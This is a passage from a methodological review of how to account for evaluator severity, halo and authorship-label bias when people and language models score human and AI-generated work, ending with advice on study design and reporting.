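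Some Rasch researchers object to making the model more flexible. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that they see a poor fit as evidence of a problem with the evaluators, the criteria or the concept, and think researchers should fix that problem instead of adapting the model. That makes sense when designing an exam, but in a comparison of agents whose scores have already been collected, a more flexible model may be the only option.

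### Summaries by people and language models

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model with personal thresholds to data that OpenAI released with a 2020 study of news summaries. The data contain 6,312 ratings by 15 trained evaluators, who scored summaries of 639 articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 19 agents that produced the summaries included people, a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article, and language models with different kinds of training. OpenAI had used human feedback to train some of the language models to produce summaries that people preferred.

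Agreement was poor to moderate among the 371 summaries with at least two evaluators. Weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. Most evaluators gave many 7s, which tends to lower kappa. For accuracy, two evaluators gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time. Three evaluators were mostly severe and three were consistently lenient. One of the severe evaluators also bunched scores in the middle of the scale.

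Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then compared three ways of ranking the agents. By raw averages, T5 was the best language model, scoring between the human summaries and the first-three-sentences baseline. A model trained on example summaries of news articles came second, and a human-feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters came third. In a Rasch-type model with no terms for evaluators, the human-feedback model moved up to second. In the many-facet model, the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a human-feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters ranked above T5, all the other language models and the human summaries.

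They conclude that raw averages misrepresented the agents, and that some looked strong only because lenient evaluators had scored them. This would matter because the adjustment changes which model looks best, but the study's design makes the explanation doubtful. Most evaluators scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so harsh and lenient people should have contributed similar shares of every agent's scores. Severity should then largely cancel out of the raw averages, as it does in a fully crossed design.

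The rankings probably changed for reasons other than evaluator severity. The larger human-feedback model had already moved up one place in the statistical model without evaluator terms, so part of the change came from switching from points to logits. Because so many scores were 7s, a small difference in points near the top of the scale can become a large one in logits. Differences in how evaluators used the scale may also have contributed, since the evaluator who favored the middle of the scale had scored the larger human-feedback model.

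The estimates also rest on few ratings. Many summaries had only one evaluator, and the 6,312 ratings average about 22 for each pairing of the 19 agents and 15 evaluators. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each agent. They call the results a "proof-of-concept" and recommend repeating the analysis with more ratings and more criteria.

### Can we compare scores from separate fits?

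Severity has no natural zero, so each Rasch fit sets its own by convention, often by making the average severity zero.

Suppose two agents are equally good, with a true quality of 1. Evaluators with severities of 0 and 1 score agent A, and evaluators with severities of 0 and −1 score agent B. Setting the average severity to zero in each fit gives:

| Agent | True severities | Severities in the fit | Quality in the fit |
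|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 |

B appears a full logit better because its evaluators were more lenient. The separate fits adjust for differences between evaluators within each panel, but not for the difference between panels that biases the comparison. If the convention instead set average quality to zero, all agents would tie.

Separate fits can be compared only if they share a common scale. Having the same people score every agent can provide one, as long as their average severity is the same for each agent. This may be roughly true of the OpenAI data, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no step that puts the 19 fits on a common scale. The human-feedback models may deserve a higher rank than their raw averages suggest, but the analysis doesn't establish that they beat the human summaries.

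The joint model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate included the agent as a further factor. It may have failed because every summary belongs to one agent, so an agent's column equals the sum of its summaries' columns. A joint model could leave out the agent and estimate one quality for each summary and one set of evaluator parameters from all the ratings together. The researcher could then average these qualities by agent.

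Sachdeva and Boudol faced the same problem when they compared a scale built from human ratings of hate speech with one built from language models' ratings. They write that differences in difficulty between survey questions can be compared across the two scales, but the difficulties themselves can't. To line the scales up, they shifted one until a question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. This works, but if people and models interpret that question differently, the difference shifts every other comparison of levels.

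Correlations don't have this problem, because they don't depend on where zero is. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one statistical model to the scores of eight people and another to the scores of 17 small language models, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. They also measured how far the scores for each summary and criterion fell from the statistical model's predictions. The rank correlation between people's and language models' deviations was 0.09. As a check, they fitted a single model to all the evaluators together and got 0.10, so fitting separately or jointly made little difference to this result.

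### Comparing two outputs at a time

A researcher can also avoid scores and ask which of two outputs is better. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, the log-odds of preferring output A to output B equal the difference in their quality, and severity cancels:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = (\theta_A - s_i) - (\theta_B - s_i) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

A harsh evaluator dislikes both outputs but can still choose between them. How evaluators use the scale also matters much less, because someone who would have rated the outputs 3 and 4 makes the same choice as someone who would have rated them 1 and 5.

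For the same reason, the choice doesn't show how much better the winner was. Suppose an AI story beats a human one in six pairs out of ten, by 1 point each time, and loses the other four by 4 points each. AI wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is 1 point lower than the human average. Both results are correct, but a publisher who will print all ten stories may care more about the average.

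*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) keeps a coarse measure of the gap. The worse translation in a pair gets 1 penalty point, or 2 if it is much worse, and neither gets any if they are about equal. If evaluators call a difference of 4 points "much worse", AI gets 8 penalty points in the example and humans get 6, which agrees with the averages. But people can disagree about where "worse" becomes "much worse", so differences in scale use are still a problem, though a milder one.

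Pairwise results also don't show how good any agent is in absolute terms. WMT used to have evaluators rank five translations of the same sentence, and it then split each ranking into pairs. Knowles explains that this showed which systems were better but not how close any of them came to a perfect translation. An earlier report on the competition noted that a system could lose more comparisons if it often faced the human translation. Counting wins is therefore unfair unless the agents face similar opponents or the analysis accounts for their opponents' strength.

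Having one evaluator score every agent's output for the same input cancels that evaluator's severity in comparisons between agents, without discarding the scores. Riley and colleagues recommend this design most strongly. In their English–German data, it roughly doubled the stability of the rankings compared with assigning translations without restrictions. Giving each evaluator equal numbers of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. However, evaluators who spread their scores widely still have more influence on the average.

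### Language models as evaluators

A language model can score every output several times, so a fully crossed design is cheap. Sunkavalli registered hypotheses in advance and collected more than 110,000 scoring responses for about $460. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese-language essays three times each, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 189 points below it, a 219-point range in severity. Yet all 12 models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so you can't tell how severe a model is from its correlation with people. On the English essays, two trained human evaluators differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with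 a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the models' severities was still 8 to 15 times that implied by the human pair.

The models also seemed to compress the scale. On the Portuguese essays, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this is a statistical artifact. Some essays are in the top fifth because a person happened to score them too generously, and any second evaluator would tend to score them lower. Sunkavalli avoided this by grouping the English essays by one person's scores and comparing the models with a second person. The compression remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. So an evaluator constant would be too simple for some sets, but no single correction for how widely evaluators spread their scores would suit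 all four.

Sunkavalli tested several corrections by using 100 essays with human scores to adjust each model and then checking it on other essays:

| Correction | Typical error, out of 1000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Shift the scores | 160 |
| Shift and stretch the scores | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution | 178 |

Adding a constant to the scores brought most of the improvement. Stretching the scores as well reduced the error only slightly more, by an amount that chance could explain. Matching the whole distribution did worse because it fitted quirks of the 100 essays. Most of the error remained in every case because the models and people disagreed about which essays were good. Having a model score the same essay more times didn't solve this either, because it made the average more stable but not more accurate.

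Models can be severe about one criterion and lenient about another. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments that people had already rated for hate speech. All nine chose the more hateful answers more readily than the median person did. But in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's severity differed significantly from its overall severity. Chance would produce only about nine such differences, even at the loosest significance level they mark, 10%. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity would predict, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide.

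For those last three questions, the models' thresholds were also out of order, so moving up to a more extreme answer could take less than the step before it. The answers in between then don't work as separate levels. The models still agreed closely about violence, so high agreement doesn't guarantee a working scale.

Severity can even depend on the prompt, so a constant estimated under one prompt may be wrong under another. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose answers indicating more hate, with their odds of moving up a category falling by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. Sunkavalli found that rewording the instructions barely changed the order of the models' severities in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

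### Halo and changes between versions

Sunkavalli measured halo, the effect of a rater's general impression on scores for separate criteria, by fitting a Rasch model and measuring how strongly the remaining errors correlated across criteria. In the planned comparison, language models scored Portuguese essays and trained people scored English ones. The correlation averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the people, which suggested that the models had more halo, but the difference in essays could also explain the gap.

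When Sunkavalli repeated the comparison on the same English essays, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median model | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone person in either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, because the second comparison was not in the original plan and the human values depended heavily on which scores went into the fit. There is better evidence that asking for each criterion in a separate request helps. Doing so roughly halved the correlation, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive models.

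The shifts in severity between versions had no consistent direction, even within one company's products:

| Change of version | Shift in average score, out of 1000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Several of these models now have newer versions, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how large such shifts can be. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed, which would make the shifts hard to notice. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift would have required about 100 essays.

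People and models would still disagree about particular outputs even after a perfect correction for severity and version. Cong and colleagues used a Rasch model to account for quality, severity, criteria and thresholds, then looked at which scores were still far from its predictions. By their measure, 75% of the summaries were hard for the language models to judge on factual consistency, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the models and 57% for people. The language models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might check facts better. But adjusting for how each evaluator uses the scale can't correct a model's failure to detect false statements in some summaries but not others.

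## What if some evaluators favor or dislike AI work?

An evaluator fixed effect does not remove an evaluator-by-agent interaction, such as one person's preference for or against AI work. We can see why by giving each evaluator a personal gap:

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + (\beta + g_i)\,D_j + \text{error}$$

Here β is the average gap between AI and human work, and *g* is how far evaluator *i*'s own gap lies from that average. Subtracting the evaluator's mean gives

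$$Y_{ij} - \bar{Y}_i = (\beta + g_i)(D_j - \bar{D}_i) + \text{error}$$

The constant α has dropped out, but *g* is still there.

Suppose an evaluator reads two human stories and two AI stories that all deserve a 6. If she takes a point off every story, she gives four 5s, and subtracting her mean leaves them all at 0. If she takes a point off only the AI stories, she gives 6, 6, 5 and 5, and subtracting her mean of 5.5 still leaves the AI stories a point behind.

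An evaluator might rate AI stories lower because she dislikes something in them, such as very polished prose, or because she knows or suspects that an AI wrote them. Researchers can isolate the effect of this belief by showing people the same work under different labels.

### The same work under different labels

The most recent of these experiments, in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), had language models rate research papers that carried different statements about the use of AI. A statement that AI had only assisted made no detectable difference. Three of the models gave lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and every model did when told that AI had done all the work. The models also lowered some papers' ratings more than others, so disclosure could change the ranking even if every paper carried a disclosure.

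Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for an AI byline among human readers. Each participant read one story of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a byline naming a human writer, a byline naming Claude, or no byline. On an index from 1 to 7 that averaged creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories scored 4.72 with the human byline, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none, and chance could explain these differences. But a sizable penalty is still possible, because only 254 people remained after exclusions and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.24 for the effect of the AI byline compared with the human one.

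Readers also differed more than the small average suggests. Willingness to recommend a story labeled as AI rose by 1.17 points for each standard deviation of positive feeling toward AI, compared with 0.39 points for a story labeled as human. Combined with the published averages, this implies that the AI label lowered willingness by roughly 1.1 points among readers one standard deviation more negative than average and raised it by roughly 0.4 among readers one standard deviation more positive. Because each person read only one story, the study can show that the penalty varies with attitudes, but not how much the label changed any one person's rating.

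Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, with 30 counterparts by GPT-4. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which passage in each pair better matched a given style. Some evaluators saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw reversed ones.

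| Labels | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure bias as the difference between the last two rows, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. Reversing the labels changes them on both passages, so these figures are larger than the effect of revealing who wrote each one. For people, correct labels lowered the AI share by 7.5 points compared with no labels.

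The published intervals match what we would get by treating every choice as independent, although each person made five choices. Even if the correct standard error were twice as large, the 13.7 points would be about three standard errors from zero. A more serious problem is that the human label named Queneau, a celebrated author, so people may have been influenced by his reputation as well as by the label saying a human wrote the text. Haverals and Martin repeated the test using only language models as evaluators, with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar bias.

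The largest body of evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* by Raj, Berg and Seamans, who ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human traits and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

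A drop of 6.2% from Todasco and Cesare's human-label average would be about 0.3 points, well within their interval, so their null result is compatible with the penalty in the larger series. Attitudes may also have changed since 2024, but a study of 254 people is too small to show whether they have.

### Blind evaluators can still guess

Most comparisons of human and AI work hide the source, so evaluators can't react to a label, but they may still guess who made the work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. Most also named a favorite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, after allowing for how often each person said "human" and how human each picture looked to people overall. The difference was 24.8 points among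 people with the most negative opinion of AI art and 16.6 points among those with the most positive.

They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems without being told who wrote them. People rated poems they believed were written by a human 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than poems they believed were written by AI. Telling other participants that a named poet, rather than an AI program, had written the poems raised their ratings by 0.81 points.

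The similar sizes don't show that suspicion lowers ratings, because readers may instead dislike a poem first and then conclude that a machine wrote it. Chen and colleagues say their data can't separate these two explanations. For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't control for each evaluator's guess when comparing AI and human work. If the guess partly reflects how good the work seemed, controlling for it would remove some of the real difference in quality.

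We can still work out how much suspicion could matter. If evaluators take the same penalty off anything they suspect, the measured AI advantage changes by

$$-\,\text{penalty} \times (\text{share of AI work suspected} - \text{share of human work suspected})$$

In the poetry experiment, readers suspected 39% of the AI poems and 45% of the human ones. Even if the whole 0.89 points came from suspicion, it would have shifted the gap by only about 0.05 points in the AI's favor, and the AI poems led by 1.12 points. People judged the pictures more accurately, suspecting 58% of the AI pictures and 37% of the human ones. A penalty of 0.89 points there would have shifted the gap by about 0.19 points against AI. So suspicion distorts the comparison more as people get better at recognizing AI work.

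Hiding labels may also work less well if evaluators know that the pool contains AI work, because they then have a reason to look for signs of AI in every output. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, describes earlier evidence of a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written content when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human work.

### What the creativity study can show about bias

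After the scoring, Maltese and colleagues asked evaluators whether they had noticed that AI made some of the outputs, and whether this had affected their judgment. Only 8 of the 70 text evaluators said they had noticed, as did 2 of the 64 who scored unusual uses and 6 of the 65 who scored drawings.

An appendix relates these answers to the scores. For the validity of texts, the ordered logit coefficient on detecting AI is −0.816 (standard error 0.239). The regression has no term for which agent wrote a text, so the coefficient compares all the scores these evaluators gave, including those for human texts, with the scores of evaluators who noticed nothing. It therefore measures overall severity rather than a penalty on AI texts.

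The regression also has separate terms for evaluators who said they favored human or AI work, so the −0.816 applies to the five who noticed but reported no effect on their judgment. The large coefficient for favoring AI, 3.552, comes from only one text evaluator, who may have rated instruction-following generously for reasons unrelated to AI.

The attitude coefficients have the same limitation. People who agreed more strongly that AI can generate relevant content gave texts higher scores on all four criteria. The regression can't distinguish general leniency from a preference for AI work, because two thirds of the text scores were for AI texts, and liking those would also raise a person's average.

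Maltese and colleagues conclude that detecting AI had no significant effect on the evaluations, but their table shows significant effects for the validity and elaboration of texts and the elaboration of drawings. These coefficients differ in sign, and each is based on only a handful of people. A test for bias would need the interaction between detection and AI authorship, which the study does not report. Only eight people noticed the AI, so an estimate of that interaction would have been very imprecise anyway.

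### What one coefficient averages

A linear regression with fixed effects gives a single estimate even when evaluators have different personal gaps. It weights each person's gap by *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of outputs the person scored and *p* is the share of those outputs produced by one of the two agents. The weights affect only precision if everyone has the same true gap, but if the true gaps differ, they also determine how much each person's opinion influences the estimate.

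Suppose one evaluator scores five outputs from each agent and puts AI one point ahead. Another scores nine from one agent and one from the other, and puts AI one point behind. Their weights are 2.5 and 0.9, so the estimate is

$$\frac{2.5 \times (+1) + 0.9 \times (-1)}{2.5 + 0.9} = +0.47$$

The two evaluators disagree completely, and their average gap is zero, but the regression puts AI almost half a point ahead.

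The regression weights each person's gap by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If each score has a noise variance of 1, the first person's gap has a variance of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4 and the second's has a variance of 1/9 + 1/1 = 1.11, so the weights are 2.5 and 0.9. Giving more weight to the better-measured gap makes sense if both people are measuring the same thing, but less so if we want to know what the average evaluator thinks.

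The problem is worst when people choose what to score. Someone who dislikes AI stories and abandons most of them will score mostly human stories, and so will have a small weight in the estimate. Someone who refuses to read any AI stories has a weight of zero. The estimate then mainly describes people who were willing to read both kinds.

### Contamination from a third agent

With two agents, the regression at least averages people's opinions of them. With three or more, the coefficient for one agent can also depend on people's opinions of another. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár call this *contamination bias* in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021).

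For example, suppose two evaluators score work by humans, a plain AI and an expert AI. Both give the plain AI the same score as the humans, but they disagree about the expert AI. Each evaluator gives all of an agent's outputs the same score, which the table shows with the number of outputs in parentheses.

| Evaluator | Human | Plain AI | Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (2 outputs) | 5 (6 outputs) | 6 (2 outputs) |
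| 2 | 5 (6 outputs) | 5 (2 outputs) | 4 (2 outputs) |

A regression with evaluator fixed effects puts the plain AI 0.25 points below the humans, although neither evaluator sees any difference.

This happens because the regression has only one coefficient for the expert AI, and its estimate is near zero. The regression therefore attributes the first evaluator's 6s partly to general leniency and raises her constant to 5.375. Her 5s, most of which went to the plain AI, are now below that constant. The second evaluator's 4s are attributed partly to severity, which lowers his constant to 4.875. His 5s went mostly to humans and are now above his constant. As a result, the evaluators' disagreement about the expert AI produces an estimated gap between the plain AI and humans.

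In a linear regression, the contamination disappears if all evaluators have the same opinion of the expert AI relative to humans, or if they all score the same mix of agents. It is also likely to be small if the mix varies but is unrelated to their opinions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found minimal bias when they reanalyzed Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes in Tennessee schools, because the differences in effects were unrelated to the chance of receiving each treatment. They found that the bias became sizable when the two were correlated. In a ratings study, this could happen if fans of a new model volunteered to score more of its work.

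Evaluators received randomly assigned outputs in both the creativity study and Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, so there is little reason to expect much contamination in either. In the example above, leaving out the expert AI's scores gives the correct gap of zero between the other two agents. Giving each evaluator a separate coefficient for each agent also works if every evaluator has scored all three agents.

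### Measuring each evaluator's gap

The simplest protection is to give every evaluator the same number of outputs from each agent. The weights are then equal, the contamination vanishes, and the fixed-effects estimate is the plain average of the evaluators' individual gaps. The estimate still includes any bias that evaluators share, so if everyone takes half a point off AI work, it will understate the quality of AI work relative to human work by half a point.

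If the mix is already uneven, a researcher can calculate each evaluator's gap and average the gaps with equal weights, as Si and colleagues did for research ideas. In the example with two evaluators, this gives zero instead of 0.47. The standard error from noise in the scores rises by about 13%, because the badly measured gap now counts as much as the well-measured one.

A model with random slopes gives an estimate in between. It estimates how much true gaps vary and adds that variance to each person's noise variance when setting the weights. If true gaps have a variance of 1, the total variances in the example are 1.4 and 2.11, and the estimate is about 0.20. The weights become more equal as the variance of the true gaps increases.

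The random-slopes model also estimates how much evaluators differ in their preference for AI or human work. Suppose evaluators rate AI work 0.2 points higher on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across evaluators. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about a third of evaluators prefer human work, which the average alone doesn't show.

Counting the people whose scores favor human work is a poor substitute for this model. If everyone prefers AI by exactly half a point and scores five outputs from each agent, with a noise variance of 1, about 21% will still give human work a higher average by chance. Evaluators also disagree about particular works regardless of who made them, so a person who happens to receive AI stories they like can appear to favor AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* describes an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which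 two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

### Is a preference about AI an error?

Researchers disagree about whether a preference for or against AI authorship is an error in the scores or part of what the scores should measure. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* treats a penalty for disclosure alone as bias. It accepts that doubts about AI-run research can be justified, but argues that a rating should judge the work. It also argues that such a penalty encourages authors to understate the AI's role, particularly in the agentic work that most needs reporting.

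The opposing argument is that authorship is part of what a creative work means. Haverals and Martin set out this view in their introduction, though they call the effect of labels a bias. Reader-response theorists hold that people always interpret a text through their expectations, including expectations about its author, and psychologists have found that readers infer an author's intentions as they read. On this view, a reader who finds a poem less moving after learning that nobody felt what it describes has not made a mistake. Roland Barthes and others argued instead that the author should be irrelevant.

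Whether favoring or disliking AI work is a defensible taste depends largely on what the evaluator was asked. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a style, such as Cockney, and changing a passage's label doesn't change how well it matches. They also found that evaluators judged identical features in opposite ways depending on the supposed author. This is hard to defend as taste, because a reader could value human authorship without describing the text differently. Taste is a better defense when the question is about enjoyment, which depends on the reader as well as the story.

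Even reported enjoyment can rest on a false belief. Claude wrote all the stories in Todasco and Cesare's study, but readers typically estimated that a story had taken 148 minutes to write when it had a human byline and 6 minutes when it had Claude's. People who estimated more time enjoyed the stories more. Some readers who saw a human byline were probably giving credit for work that nobody had done, so the ratings under the human label aren't a neutral baseline for judging the effect of the AI label.

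How the scores will be used also matters. A publisher who has to disclose AI authorship needs to know how readers respond to labeled stories, including readers who would refuse to recommend them. A developer choosing between two versions of a model would learn more from blind scores. In either case, the average gap should come with an estimate of how much evaluators differ, because a gap near zero can mean that they are all indifferent or that they are divided.

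## What do researchers do in practice, and how should a study be designed and reported?

Researchers who score human and AI work handle differences between evaluators in five main ways, and they usually follow the convention in their field. The choice matters less in a balanced design, where the methods give the same gap between agents and differ only in their estimates of its uncertainty.

### What each field does

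Creativity researchers average the evaluators' scores and report how reliable the average is. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, did this in an experiment where 486 people each proposed a new use for car parts such as cameras or speakers, either alone or with help from GPT-4.1. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department scored every idea, and the analysis used each idea's average score. The average had a consistency intraclass correlation of 0.60, which implies about 0.27 for a single evaluator. When the model rewrote people's ideas, quality was 0.55 standard deviations higher than without AI.

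Differences in severity cancel here because all four experts scored everything. Noise in their averages still shrinks the standardized gap, because it increases the standard deviation that the gap is divided by. If only 60% of the variance in the averages reflects true quality, the gap would be about 0.55/√0.60, or 0.71, standard deviations of true quality. With a panel of 20, the standardized gap for the same ideas would have been larger because the averages would have been less noisy.

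Economists and management researchers tend to keep the individual scores, add a constant for each evaluator and cluster the standard errors. In *Too Late to Prune*, adding the constants barely changed the standard error of the gap between early and late access, from 0.153 to 0.148. The standard errors are clustered by team because AI access was randomly assigned by team. The study also ran a randomization test, which shuffled the early and late labels 10,000 times among teams with the same task and counted how often the shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one. This gave a p-value of 0.021 without relying on a formula for the standard error.

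Psychologists fit mixed models, and researchers in other fields have adopted them. In a supplementary analysis for *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, 203 people gave 8,120 ratings to 200 human product ideas, some in the original wording and some rephrased by AI. The model has random effects for both people and ideas, and lets the effect of rephrasing vary across both. Rephrasing changed purchase intent by 0.007 (interval −0.009 to 0.023), from a baseline of about 0.56.

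The same table gives an intraclass correlation of 0.30, which is easy to misread as the reliability of a rating. It is the sum of the variance between raters (0.02) and the variance between ideas (0.01), divided by the total variance (0.10). Ideas account for only about a tenth of the variance, while raters account for about a fifth.

Educational testing companies fit rater models, but only after trying to prevent differences in severity between evaluators. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that these companies train and calibrate large pools of experienced evaluators, while AI projects often hire crowd workers or temporary specialists. The two researchers suggest using the estimated severities to find people who need retraining, for example by flagging anyone outside the middle 95% of the pool. But this rule flags about 5% of any large pool, even if everyone in it is good at scoring.

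Language-technology papers often report average scores and an agreement figure. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written surveys of scientific literature, three people scored 40 of the surveys on seven criteria. Average kappa was above 0.80 among the people, among the language models used as evaluators, and between the two groups. *DeepSurvey-Bench* cites this agreement as evidence that its evaluation is reliable. Agreement that high makes large differences in severity unlikely, but it can't rule out a bias that all the evaluators share, and it doesn't provide a standard error for the difference between two systems' scores.

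### What papers leave out

Two large surveys from 2026 count what language-technology papers report. One, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-generated text.

| Reported in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Criteria that people scored | 98% |
| Number of outputs scored | 85% |
| Number of evaluators | 77% |
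| An agreement figure | 46% |
| A standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | 9% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper had three evaluators and 170 outputs. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however thin, so the table overstates how thoroughly papers report their evaluations. Their reliability check covered only five papers. They also report agreement on yes-or-no questions inconsistently, giving 73% in the sample paragraph they offer as a reporting template and 81% in their methods section.

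Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 scoring and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model's labels matched those that people had agreed on after discussion in about 80% of cases, roughly as often as two people working separately matched each other. By this count, the papers reported the number of items for 86% of tasks, but the instructions that evaluators received for only 34% and any account of the evaluators' training for only 19%.

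Papers that used people to evaluate AI models documented less than papers that used people to build datasets. Reporting did not clearly jump after the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, and its earlier upward trend flattened. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading.

The surveys differ on how often papers report recruitment. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found recruitment information for 90% of tasks, while Mei and colleagues found that 65% of papers did not name a recruitment platform. A statement such as "We asked students" would count in the first survey but not in the second. The first survey also searched for papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, and those papers probably describe annotation more fully.

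Neither survey reports how often papers explain which evaluator scored which output. This explanation is the most important detail to include when comparing agents, because without it a reader can't tell whether differences in evaluator severity biased the gap between agents, added noise to it, or canceled out.

### What the guidance covers

Recent guidance covers in detail how to describe evaluators and measure agreement. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' minimum list includes recruitment, training, language proficiency, expertise, pay, and the numbers of evaluators, items and evaluators per item. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, adds that an agreement figure needs a confidence interval, a description of who rated what, and an account of missing scores.

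In *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says evaluators should state their statistical model and which of two quantities they are estimating. *Benchmark accuracy* is an AI model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST demonstrates mixed models on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and finds that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages but require more assumptions.

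AI 800-3 concerns test questions, not human evaluators, so it gives no advice on how to handle differences in how severely they rate. But its distinction applies directly to the choice between treating the scored outputs as fixed and treating them as a sample.

### Why the fields disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether evaluators who give different scores have made an error. Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one shared truth from tasks where each person has their own, and propose a way to test which description better fits a set of labels. Language-technology researchers grew used to labels with a right answer, such as whether a word is a noun, and agreement is a sensible check on such labels. Agreement is a poorer check on ratings of a story's originality, because two careful readers can differ and both be right.

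Researchers in different fields also use the scores for different purposes. An exam board has to be fair to each candidate, so it must correct every individual score. An economist who has randomly assigned a treatment usually needs only the average difference between groups, and can simply remove differences between evaluators. Psychologists want results that hold for new people and new materials, so they treat both as samples. Creativity researchers often correlate a person's average score with that person's other traits, which requires one reliable score per work.

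These purposes explain the habits but don't justify every use of them. For example, the agreement figure used in language technology describes the labels, so it doesn't support a claim about AI models in general.

### Designing the study

Researchers should first decide whose judgment and which outputs their claim is about. "Experts" can mean people with very different levels of experience. Maier and colleagues required at least five months in an innovation department, while the experts in *Too Late to Prune* had five to ten years of industry experience. If the claim is about what an AI model typically writes, the researcher should sample its outputs by a fixed rule and record the model version and prompt, because picking the best outputs by hand tests the picker's judgment as well as the model.

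A small pilot can show how many items and evaluators a study needs. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* teaches this use of generalizability theory, in which researchers first estimate the variances and then calculate how many of each would reach a target reliability. For a comparison of agents, the standard error of the gap between them is the better target.

Each evaluator should get a random selection with the same number of outputs from every agent, so that differences in severity cancel when the agents are compared. Several evaluators should score each output, and the groups should overlap so that every panel shares members with others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five evaluators per output. With a balanced assignment, researchers can estimate the gap between agents without several scores per output, but they need those scores to separate an evaluator's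 opinion of an output from the output's quality.

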